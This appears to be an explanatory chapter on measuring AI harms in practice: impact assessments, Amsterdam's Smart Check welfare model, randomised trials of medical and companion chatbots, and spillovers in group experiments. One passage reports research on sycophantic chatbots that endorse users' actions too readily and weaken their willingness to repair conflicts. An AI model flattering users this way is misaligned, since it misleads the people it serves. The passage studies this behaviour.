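The CDC could judge the reports about RotaShield because New York hospitals had recorded how common bowel obstruction was before the vaccine existed. Organisations that deploy AI seldom have such figures unless they decide early to collect them. Those that do usually make the decision during an impact assessment, a structured account, normally written before deployment, of whom a system may harm, how, and what its operators will do about it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces the algorithmic version to a 2018 proposal by Reisman and colleagues, who modelled it on environmental assessment.

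### How to carry one out

Suppose a regional health service wants a chatbot to answer callers who ask whether they need a doctor. The assessors begin by describing the system and its setting: which model it uses, who calls and at what hours, what callers do now, and whether a nurse sees the advice. The description should give the setting as much space as the software. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) argues that many effects of AI arise from how people in a particular setting adapt to a system, misuse it or rely on it too much, and that evaluations of a model's abilities mostly overlook these effects.

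Next, the assessors list the people affected. The list starts with callers, including those who speak little English and may hang up without getting advice. It also includes patients in the emergency department, who will wait longer if the chatbot sends too many people there. These patients never use the chatbot, so they will not appear in its logs.

The assessors then write each suspected harm as a causal chain. For example, the chatbot tells a caller with early appendicitis to wait until morning, the caller waits, and the appendix ruptures. Staff can check each step separately, by testing the chatbot with invented callers and by phoning real ones to ask what they did next. "The chatbot may give poor advice" is too vague to investigate. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) found this analysis missing from a completed Canadian assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews, which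 contained little about why the tool might have undesirable effects.

Each chain needs an outcome and a data source. Complaints are easy to count, but a patient with a ruptured appendix may never connect it with the chatbot. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) summarises an argument by Metcalf, Moss and colleagues that the "impacts" in an assessment must stay as close as possible to the harms people suffer. For the health service, the plan might look like this:

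| Suspected harm | Outcome | Data source | Baseline | Suspend the chatbot if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Callers with appendicitis come in too late | Share of appendicitis patients with a rupture | Surgical records | 20% | 63 or more of 250 patients in six months |
| Needless visits delay everyone in the emergency department | Median wait | Department's log | 130 minutes | Above 160 minutes for two months running |
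| Callers with little English give up | Share who get advice | Call log and follow-up survey | 85% | Below 75% in any quarter |

Baseline data must come from before launch, because nobody can observe the old arrangement undisturbed afterwards. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) recommends starting any such analysis by stating the possible counterfactuals and asking whether anyone could discover them. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (2026) treats introducing a system as a policy change, whose effect researchers can estimate by comparing decisions made with and without the system. The health service might therefore launch in half its districts first.

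Finally, the assessors decide which results would stop the deployment. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, describes such risk thresholds, which are often based on measurable indicators and require specific action once a system crosses them. At the baseline rate of 20%, 250 patients would have about 50 ruptures, and chance alone would produce 63 or more only about 3% of the time. A threshold of 63 would therefore rarely cause a false alarm, but if the true rate rose to 25%, it would be reached only about half the time. To detect such a rise more reliably, the service could lower the threshold, which would cause more false alarms, or wait for more patients, which would allow more harm in the meantime.

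The effect can also be hard to see when only some patients used the chatbot. If a fifth of the appendicitis patients had consulted it and their rupture rate doubled, the overall rate would rise only from 20% to 24%. Hospitals should therefore ask every appendicitis patient on admission whether they consulted the chatbot, and should add that question to the form before launch.

### What the main instruments require

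Canada's federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for any system that makes administrative decisions about clients or helps officials make them. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, staff answer 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. A system with up to 25% of the risk points falls in Level I (little or no impact), up to 50% in Level II, up to 75% in Level III, and anything higher in Level IV (very high impact). A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points may deduct 15% from its risk score.

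That deduction can change which rules apply to a system. A system with 90 risk points scores 53%, which is Level III. If the department also earns 62 mitigation points, the score drops to 76.5, or 45%, and the system moves to Level II. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a human must make the final decision at Level III and the department's most senior official must approve the system. Neither rule applies at Level II. One completed form, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model that helps sort employment-insurance work, shows 30 points and Level I, where the directive required no peer review.

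In the scoring, questions about data can add up to 55 points, slightly more than the 52 available for questions about impact. Staff who do not know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score, so a department that never looked into an effect can get a lower risk score than one that looked and found it. Departments complete the form at the start of design and again before launch, so they can replace guesses with findings.

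The table compares Canada's assessment with the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 of the EU AI Act, the international standard ISO/IEC 42005:2025, and the systemic risk assessments that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of large platforms.

| Instrument | Who must complete it | What it covers | What becomes public | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's assessment | Federal departments, before launch | Project, system, data, effects and safeguards, with a score | The final results | Duties that rise with the impact level |
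| Article 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms using AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance, before first use of most high-risk systems | How, how long and how often they will use the system, who is affected, risks, human oversight, and the response if harm occurs | Public authorities enter a summary in an EU database, with exceptions such as policing | The user organisation notifies a regulator |
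| ISO/IEC 42005 | Nobody, since it is voluntary guidance | Uses and foreseeable misuse, data, setting, affected people, benefits and harms | Whatever the organisation chooses | Whatever the organisation chooses |
| Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, every year and before critical new features | Illegal content, fundamental rights, elections and public debate, health and minors | A report, published after an independent audit | The company must reduce the risks, and the European Commission can impose fines |

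Article 27 puts the duty on the organisation that uses the system, which knows the setting, rather than on the developer. It will bind these organisations once the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply. The Digital Services Act covers societal harm most broadly, because it requires companies to consider effects on elections and public debate as well as on their own users. Yet an organisation could satisfy any of the four without saying what result would lead it to end the deployment. Article 27 comes closest, since it requires a plan for what to do if the risks materialise.

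The rules on consultation are similarly loose. Canadian departments must record whom they consulted, and a peer-review guide from the Government of Canada recommends including affected groups where possible. The Act encourages consultation in a recital, an explanatory passage without binding force, but Article 27 does not require it.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to help detect incorrect welfare applications. Until then, a caseworker reviewed each application and could refer it to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city hoped that a model would flag fewer applications than caseworkers did and that a larger share of those flagged would contain errors, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment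 To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

The team chose a type of model whose workings staff can inspect and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics of each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. The city assessed the project's effects on data protection and human rights. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check, an employee also checked each flagged application as a safeguard before a full investigation began.

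The city's data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and advocates, objected. The team dropped age and several other variables in response. In March 2022 the council called for the whole experiment to end, writing that using an algorithm was "disproportionate" because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city continued.

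To test for bias, the team ran its first model on about a year of recent applications. Experts then reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an independent analysis of data that the city supplied, calculated four measures for the first model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
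|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the fourth. The city chose to equalise the share of each group wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers as a baseline, which few organisations do. The caseworkers showed the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

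The team corrected the model by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants whose cases had deserved investigation, it gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and it did the reverse among the other applicants. The gap between the two groups in wrong flags almost disappeared. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong widened, and the model became more biased against full-time parents, a group the city had not examined. No reweighting can equalise every measure at once if the groups differ in how often their applications need investigation.

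In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model. Lighthouse Reports found that the bias had reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones. The number of investigations mostly increased, but the chance that one would find a problem barely changed. The cut-off score was probably too low, because more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people. The city could easily have raised the cut-off, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

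The city's own account on openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable. It reports that the model seemed to outperform the old method, with fewer wrong flags, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The pilot could not easily resolve the disagreement about performance. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city had no side-by-side comparison.

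The pilot's small sample may explain the disagreement about bias. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, making the women's rate 22% higher than the men's. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.9 to 5.3 percentage points, so the data would also be consistent with no difference. The city would have needed about 3,200 men and 3,200 women, four times the size of the pilot, to have an 80% chance of detecting such a gap.

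In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. No pilot could have provided that certainty, because a larger sample narrows the range of possible bias but never reduces it to zero. Stopping also returned applicants to the caseworkers, whose own bias the city had just measured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called the choice "a bit like no decision". It would have been more useful to set the largest acceptable gap between groups, compare it with the caseworkers' gap, and specify how many applications were needed to judge whether the system met the limit. The city roughly estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

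### Do assessments change decisions?

In Amsterdam, consultation changed which variables the model used, but the city decided to stop only after the live pilot. The written assessments had all supported going ahead, but they also committed the city to measuring bias. Without those measurements, the alderman would have had much less reason to stop.

A duty to assess can also matter because regulators can enforce it. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, an app that rewarded users with points for watching videos and inviting friends. The European Commission opened proceedings because TikTok had not first assessed risks such as addiction, as the Digital Services Act requires. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and later made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU. The case shows little about whether completing the assessment would have led TikTok to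 change its plans.

Canada's published forms provide limited evidence. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) reports that departments had published 22 by August 2024, nearly half of them from the immigration department. Departments have to publish a form only before a system goes into production, so a project that officials abandoned after an early assessment might never appear in the collection. The evidence overall consists of a few cases, with no comparison group of unassessed projects.

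Critics say that assessments easily become paperwork, written by the party that wants the system. Canadian departments, for instance, score themselves. Assessments can also miss what matters most to the people affected. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared Canada's assessment of a visa-triage system with applicants' discussions on Reddit and found that the assessment did not adequately capture the harm of waiting and delay. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, similarly criticised the country's public register of 409 government AI systems, which they say offers "visibility without contestability". *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws partly on Californian environmental law and proposes going beyond disclosure to give organisations a substantive duty to prevent discrimination.

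Defenders can reply that even a self-serving document gives outsiders something to test. Kaye reports that William Tao, a lawyer whose clients are affected by the immigration department's algorithms, relies on the department's assessments as his main public source about them. A supplementary report published with one assessment helped lawyers discover that travel history and country of origin influence how a system sorts applicants. Amsterdam claimed in its register entry, before the Smart Check pilot ended, that the system would treat groups more equally than caseworkers did and cause fewer needless investigations. Journalists could later compare both claims with the results.

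This defence works only if the assessment makes claims that could turn out to be false. A weak assessment often lists risks such as "possible bias" with no measurable outcome, so no later finding can contradict it. If it has no baseline, its authors can blame any bad figure on conditions that existed before the launch. Without a stopping condition, they can respond to each disappointing result by asking for more time, as Smart Check's managers did when they wanted perhaps another 12 months. If they consulted nobody who would live with the system, they probably missed harms that those people could have quickly named. A reviewer should ask what objections people raised and what the authors changed in response, because a list of meetings shows neither.

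## Randomised trials of AI systems with individual users

A randomised trial can test whether the harms predicted in an impact assessment happen. As in a drug trial, researchers randomly assign people to use either the system or a comparator and compare the outcomes. Amsterdam's live pilot of Smart Check had no such comparison group.

### Designing a trial

Suppose the health service wants to trial its advice chatbot before offering it to everyone. It first has to decide who takes part. Volunteers from a website would probably be comfortable with computers and fluent in English, whereas the impact assessment raised concerns about callers who speak little English. Enrolling ordinary callers gives a more relevant result, but the service must then get consent from people who may be in pain and keep a nurse ready to step in.

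The next choice is the comparator. The trial could compare the chatbot with the existing phone line, with no advice, or with another version of the chatbot, and each comparison measures a different effect.

The trial could measure an outcome from the assessment's causal chain, such as what advice callers remember, whether they reach a hospital in time, or whether an appendix ruptures. The later steps matter more to patients but happen less often. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, warn that researchers often settle for whatever a digital platform already records, such as how much people engage with health messages. They ask researchers to explain how such a measure relates to people's welfare, or to collect a better one.

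The trial must also last long enough for the harm to appear. An appendix can rupture within days, but emotional dependence on a chatbot might take months to develop. In the APPROVe trial of Vioxx, the difference between the groups became visible only after 18 months.

### Sample size and registration

The number of participants depends on how common the outcome is and how small a change the researchers want to detect. For an outcome that each person either has or does not have, the usual formula is

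n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of people in each group, p₁ is the rate of the outcome with the comparator, and p₂ is the rate with the system. The constant z₁ sets the risk of a false alarm and is 1.96 for the customary 5%. The constant z₂ sets the power, which is the probability of detecting the difference if it exists, and is 0.84 for 80%. The part in square brackets measures how much results vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

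Suppose that a severe harm affects 1 person in 1,000 without a chatbot and 2 in 1,000 with it. Then

n = 7.85 × (0.000999 + 0.001996) / 0.001² ≈ 23,500

The trial needs 23,500 people in each group, or 47,000 in all. The table gives the results for some other changes.

| Rate with the comparator | Rate with the system | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 1,100 |
| 10% | 10.5% | 57,800 |
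| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 23.5 million |

The first row matches the health service's worry about ruptured appendixes. The service treats about 500 appendicitis patients a year, so enrolling 2,200 would take more than four years, even if every one of them called first. It would do better to measure an earlier, more common step, such as whether callers with warning signs reach a hospital the same day. The second row matches the earlier example of a product that gives 50,000 additional people depression, an effect that few trials could detect.

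A trial of 1,000 people cannot rule out rare severe harm. With 500 in each group and the rates in the third row, researchers would expect one case among chatbot users and half a case among the others. They would have a 37% chance of seeing no cases among the users. By the rule of three, seeing none would still be consistent with a rate as high as 6 in 1,000.

If only half of the people assigned to a chatbot use it, the difference between the groups shrinks by about half, and the trial needs about four times as many people to detect it. Yet most trials are small. Rokach (2026), in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, found 8,532 AI-related studies in the main US trial registry by the end of April 2026. Only 30.5% were randomised, and the median enrolment was 193. Some are presumably pilots, which Wilder and Zhou recommend for testing whether a system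 is workable, but not for judging its effects.

Before collecting data, researchers should publicly register the outcomes they will measure and how they will analyse them. Otherwise they can try many analyses and report whichever gives a striking result. If a system has no effect and researchers make 20 independent comparisons, the chance that at least one looks statistically significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Wilder and Zhou point out that machine-learning conferences do not require registration, although many journals require it for field experiments.

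### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast screening suits a randomised trial because the task and the comparator are both well defined. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared this with a procedure in which AI sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and highlighted suspicious areas. The trial randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022.

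The main outcome was interval cancer, meaning breast cancer that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years. The AI procedure uses fewer readings, so the first concern was that it might miss more cancers. The trial therefore used a non-inferiority design, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a stated margin, in this case 20%.

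ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that 82 of 53,043 women in the AI group had an interval cancer, compared with 93 of 52,872 in the other group. The AI group's rate was 0.88 times as high (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The procedure passed because the upper limit was just below 1.20. ecancer presents the result as a 12% reduction, but the data are also consistent with an 18% rise, or about 32 more interval cancers per 100,000 women.

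The evidence that AI helps to find cancers is stronger. Screening caught 338 of the 420 cancers in the AI group (80.5%) and 262 of the 355 in the other group (73.8%). Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both. The AI group had 76 more cancers detected at screening but only 11 fewer in the following two years, leaving a difference of 65. Some of these extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that the next screening would have caught, and others might never have caused trouble. Later rounds of screening should help to distinguish these possibilities.

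The researchers also checked for harm during the trial. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. This was enough to show that detection had not fallen. AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, so it would be an improvement even if accuracy stayed the same. The trial tested one AI system on one type of mammography machine in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. A hospital with less experienced staff could get different results.

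### Trials of chatbots and the people who use them

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to type, speak with a neutral-voiced chatbot or speak with a more expressive one, and to discuss a personal topic, an impersonal one or anything they liked. This made nine groups of about 109 people. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

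On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and socialised slightly less. But every group used a chatbot, so the researchers could not separate the chatbot's effect from the effects of holidays or the season.

Random assignment allows comparisons between versions. After adjusting for daily use, Fang and colleagues found that people who used either voice version were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. The adjustment is a weakness because the version affected how long people used the system. They spent 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the expressive voice. Adjusting for something the assignment changed can bring back the differences between groups that randomisation removed.

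Participants who talked to the chatbot for longer each day ended the study lonelier and more dependent, and spent less time with other people. This is a correlation, since participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have felt lonelier and therefore talked more, and controlling for loneliness at the start would not remove this problem. To learn the effects of heavy use, researchers would have to randomise the amount of use, for example by capping it for half of the participants. Even the heaviest user in this trial averaged under 28 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

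Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, included a comparison group with no assigned chatbot. They gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios, such as a young man with a sudden severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The fourth, the comparison group, could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

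When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the fourth group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming conditions. The fourth group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

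The transcripts suggest that the knowledge was lost in two steps. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, often because they lacked information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. Participants then failed to include many of the correct suggestions in their answers. Tests without people did not predict these losses. When a second language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but it did well on different scenarios than people did.

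Doctors made better use of AI in the randomised part of *First, do NOHARM* by Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025, later revised), run in April 2026. In this crossover trial, 101 US doctors each handled six cases adapted from real requests for a specialist's advice: two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked, in varying order. Comparing doctors with themselves removes the effect of differences in skill between them, although what a doctor learns on one case can carry over to the next. The study scored the 606 written plans against lists of actions that specialists had rated as helpful or harmful.

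Doctors wrote better plans when they had access to AI. The main analysis compared cases as assigned, including those in which the doctor ignored the AI. This intention-to-treat analysis protects the comparison because doctors who choose to use AI may differ from those who do not. The advantage was larger when doctors actually used the AI, but Wu and colleagues treat that result as exploratory. Assisted doctors still scored below many AI systems working alone. They often left out the model's good suggestions. If they had added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than GPT-5.4 did as they had used it.

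These two studies differ in their users, models and tasks, so they do not show why AI improved the doctors' answers but not the public's. Both indicate that a model's score alone is a poor estimate of what people will achieve with it.

### How the comparator can reverse a result

Wu and colleagues also calculated that a doctor doing nothing could have led to severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for advice from the AI models. A model with a harm rate near the top of that range would be a poor substitute for a specialist but could still be better than no care.

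Ben Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026) that this problem affects much of the research on chatbots. The comparator can determine both how large an effect looks and whether it looks harmful or beneficial. One of Tappin's examples is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), a study in *Science* of chatbots that agree with users too readily. The study found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people, those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot became less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it.

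The experiments in which participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives compared a sycophantic chatbot with a less sycophantic one. Tappin objects that most people would otherwise have talked to a partner or a friend, who might have taken their side even more readily. The 49% figure has a similar weakness, because the humans in that comparison were mostly advice columnists and strangers on Reddit.

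The trial of Therabot, a chatbot that experts had adapted for mental health treatment, may be biased in the opposite direction. Tappin reports that people with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders who used Therabot improved over four weeks relative to those on a waiting list for it. Knowing that they are waiting for help may make people feel worse, which would exaggerate the benefit. The trial also could not show that Therabot was as good as a human therapist, because no participant was assigned to one, although the university's publicity hinted at that conclusion.

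A series of loneliness experiments, which Tappin also describes, used several comparators. In one, people spent 15 minutes either talking to GPT-3, talking to a stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount after talking to GPT-3 or the stranger, and did not fall in the other two groups, so the chatbot's apparent benefit depended on the comparator. None of the experiments compared talking to a chatbot with spending time with friends or family.

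A simple calculation shows how the sign can change. Suppose that people score 40 on a loneliness scale after an evening with a chatbot, 44 after an evening alone and 37 after an evening with a friend. The chatbot lowers loneliness by 4 points compared with being alone and raises it by 3 compared with seeing a friend. If a share w of users would otherwise have seen a friend and the rest would have been alone, the average effect is

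3w − 4(1 − w) = 7w − 4

The chatbot makes its users lonelier on average if w is above 4/7 (about 57%). Two well-run trials with different comparators could reach opposite conclusions, and neither would show what w is.

Tappin concludes that the correct comparator for measuring the effect of chatbots on society is "whatever people would have been doing otherwise". This is right for judging whether people are better or worse off because chatbots exist, but other decisions need other comparators. A developer can choose how sycophantic its chatbot is, so it should compare versions. A version that makes users less willing to apologise than another version does is worse, even if using it is better than brooding alone. A health ministry that could pay for either Therabot or more therapists should compare those two, even if most patients currently get neither.

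The sycophancy experiments had the right kind of comparator for the developer's decision, but one of them used an extreme version. The researchers told the comparison chatbot to regard the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. No developer would release such a chatbot, so a neutral one would have given a more useful estimate.

Researchers do not always need to know in advance what people would do without the AI system, because they can leave the comparison group free to choose, as Bean and colleagues did. But once chatbots are common, many people in that group will use one anyway, which shrinks the difference between the groups. Researchers can instead ask existing users to stop for a few weeks. That measures the effect of giving up a chatbot, which may differ from the effect of never having started. Participants can use diaries to record what they do with the freed time,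 though Tappin cautions that people's memories and stated intentions are unreliable.

Widespread use of chatbots can also change the alternatives to them. In Tappin's example, the friend someone would have called is now busy with a chatbot. Taking the chatbot away from one person does not make the friend available again, so a trial with individual users cannot recreate life before chatbots.

The choice of baseline also matters legally. The EU AI Act prohibits manipulative systems that lead people into significantly harmful decisions they would not otherwise have taken, but Tappin found nothing in the Act or its guidelines that specifies the baseline for that comparison.

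### When models change faster than trials finish

The Swedish trial enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026. Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024 and published them in 2026. Chatbot developers release new models much faster than this, so critics can object that a trial's results describe a product nobody uses any more.

An organisation can avoid the problem by freezing a version, which means deploying the system it tested and changing it only after further testing. This suits a hospital that buys a screening tool for one purpose. It is less practical for a chatbot that runs on a supplier's servers, because the supplier may withdraw the old model. Freezing a version also means going without improvements that might prevent harm.

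Researchers can also test the effects of a behaviour that many models share. The sycophancy experiments varied how readily a chatbot agreed with its user, so the results should be informative about later models that agree as readily. The versions being compared must differ only in the behaviour of interest. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, the instructions that made the voice more expressive also changed what the chatbot said, so researchers cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

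An adaptive trial, which allows planned changes while it runs, can add a group for each new version of an AI system while continuing to enrol a comparison group. Analysts should compare the people assigned to each version with comparison-group members who enrolled during the same period, since other conditions may have changed over time.

When a risk-prediction model is updated, researchers can reuse results from a trial of the earlier version. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers a trial in which patients whom a model rates as high-risk receive either an extra intervention or usual care. Researchers run the updated model on the earlier participants' data. If both models rate a patient as high-risk, that patient's result also counts as evidence about the new model. The researchers then recruit mainly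 patients whom only the new model rates as high-risk.

In a simulated series of breast-screening trials, this reduced enrolment by 46.6% and saved over $2.8 million at the same 80% power. The saving depends on how often the models agree. An earlier model built for the same purpose also selected 46.6% of the mammograms that one model placed in its riskiest 5%, but a model that predicted breast density selected only 2.5% of them. The populations, outcomes and treatments must also be similar in both trials, and doctors must follow the models' advice to the same extent. The method is harder to apply to chatbots, because two models rarely give identical replies and small differences in wording may affect what people do.

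In *Just Trial Once*, Chen and Oberst (2025) ask what an old trial can establish about a new model without recruiting more participants. They allow for the fact that doctors may trust an accurate model more and respond to its alerts differently. Suppose a hospital tested a model that alerts staff to high-risk patients, and an update also alerts them to a further 5% of patients. Because nobody at that level of risk received an alert in the trial, all of these patients could die or all could survive, so the estimate of overall survival has a range of at least 5 percentage points. Chen and Oberst therefore recommend testing several models in the original trial, which covers more combinations of patients and alerts and lets researchers check some of the method's assumptions.

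Some findings also hold for later models. People using GPT-4o in 2024 did worse than the model could do alone, and doctors using GPT-5.4 in 2026 also did worse than that model could alone, even though it helped them.

### Signs of a misleading trial

Dropout can hide harm if the people harmed are the ones who leave. Suppose 500 people use a chatbot and 500 do not, and 50 users and 25 non-users become distressed. If half of the distressed users quit before the last questionnaire, the researchers find distress in 25 of 475 users (5.3%) and 25 of 500 non-users (5%), although the true rate among users is 10%, twice the rate among non-users. A reviewer should look for the number of people who left each group and their reasons. In the study by Bean and colleagues, 101 people left after the tasks had begun, between 20 and 30 from each group. Similar numbers are reassuring, but people can leave different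 groups for different reasons. The best protection is to keep contacting people who stop using the system and to analyse them in the group they were randomly assigned to.

Role-played tasks are safer and cheaper than real ones, but the participants have nothing at stake. Someone reading about a severe headache feels no pain or fear and cannot notice a symptom that the text leaves out. A real patient might describe the problem more fully, or might panic and describe it worse, so it is hard to know which way the result is biased. In the NOHARM study, no patient received the care that the doctors proposed, so its scores measure the quality of the plans and not their effect on anyone's health.

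Trials can also mislead if they measure outcomes only while people are using the system. A 15-minute conversation can relieve loneliness for an afternoon but leave the person no less lonely a month later. A trial of a companion chatbot should contact participants again months later, including those who stopped using it in the first week. A trial of a tutoring chatbot should test students after taking it away.

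## Experiments on groups and platforms, where effects spread between people

A trial that randomly assigns individuals depends on the assumption that one participant's use of the system does not affect the others. But pupils copy from each other, job applicants compete for the same posts, and people on a social network read what their friends write. An effect of one person's use on someone else is called a spillover, and it can make even a well-run trial produce wrong results.

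Suppose that 1,000 people in a town apply for 100 similar jobs, and that help from a language model makes an applicant 1.5 times as likely to be hired as a rival without it. The number of jobs does not change. If s is the share of applicants who use the model and r is the hiring rate among the rest, total hires must still come to 10% of applicants:

r(1 − s) + 1.5rs = 0.10, so r = 0.10 / (1 + 0.5s)

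| Share using the model | Users hired | Non-users hired | All applicants hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 14.3% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 50% | 12% | 8% | 10% |
| 90% | 10.3% | 6.9% | 10% |
| 100% | 10% | – | 10% |

A trial that gave the model to half of the applicants would find that 12% of users and 8% of non-users got jobs. This result would help a single applicant decide whether to use the model, but giving it to everyone would not get more people hired. No applicant would gain, and anyone who paid for a subscription would be slightly worse off. The trial would also have harmed its comparison group, since 40 of those 500 people would find work instead of 50.

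Spillovers can also hide most of an effect. In 2010 researchers randomised which of 61 million Facebook users saw messages encouraging them to vote. According to *Social influence and political mobilization*, the messages increased turnout by about 60,000 votes directly and by another 280,000 through the influence of friends. Simply comparing people who received a message with people who did not would have missed most of these votes.

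### Assigning whole groups

The usual remedy is to randomise groups large enough to contain most of the spillover. In the jobs example, researchers could give the model to every applicant in 20 towns and to nobody in 20 others, and they would find the same hiring rate in both. If they added towns where half of the applicants got the model, they could also compare the hiring rate of non-users there (8%) with that of applicants in towns without it (10%). The difference measures how much the users reduce other applicants' chances of being hired.

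The right group to randomise depends on how the effect spreads. A class is probably large enough if students copy each other, and a workplace is probably large enough if colleagues pass work to each other. To find out whether the health service's chatbot lengthens emergency waits for people who never use it, the service would have to randomise districts. If patients often cross district boundaries, even districts are too small.

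An organisation that has already decided to launch everywhere can still randomise the order in which places get the system. The health service could start the chatbot in three of its twelve districts each quarter, in random order. Analysts would compare districts that had started with those still waiting in the same months, to avoid mistaking the effects of a winter flu outbreak for those of the chatbot. The comparison ends when the last three districts start, nine months after the first, so analysts could not use it to detect a harm that takes a year to appear.

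With too few groups, any result is inconclusive. If the service had only four districts and launched the chatbot in two chosen at random, there would be six possible pairs. Even if the chatbot had no effect, the two districts that got it would have the longest waits one time in six. With eight districts there are 70 ways to choose four, so the chance of the chatbot districts having the four longest waits would fall to one in 70.

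### The design effect

People in the same group also tend to resemble each other, so each additional person from a group adds less information. Pupils in one class share a teacher and a timetable, for example, so the twentieth pupil's exam result adds less than the first pupil's. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, ρ, the share of the variation in an outcome that lies between groups. It is 0 if classes differ no more than random sets of pupils would, and 1 if everyone in a class gets the same result.

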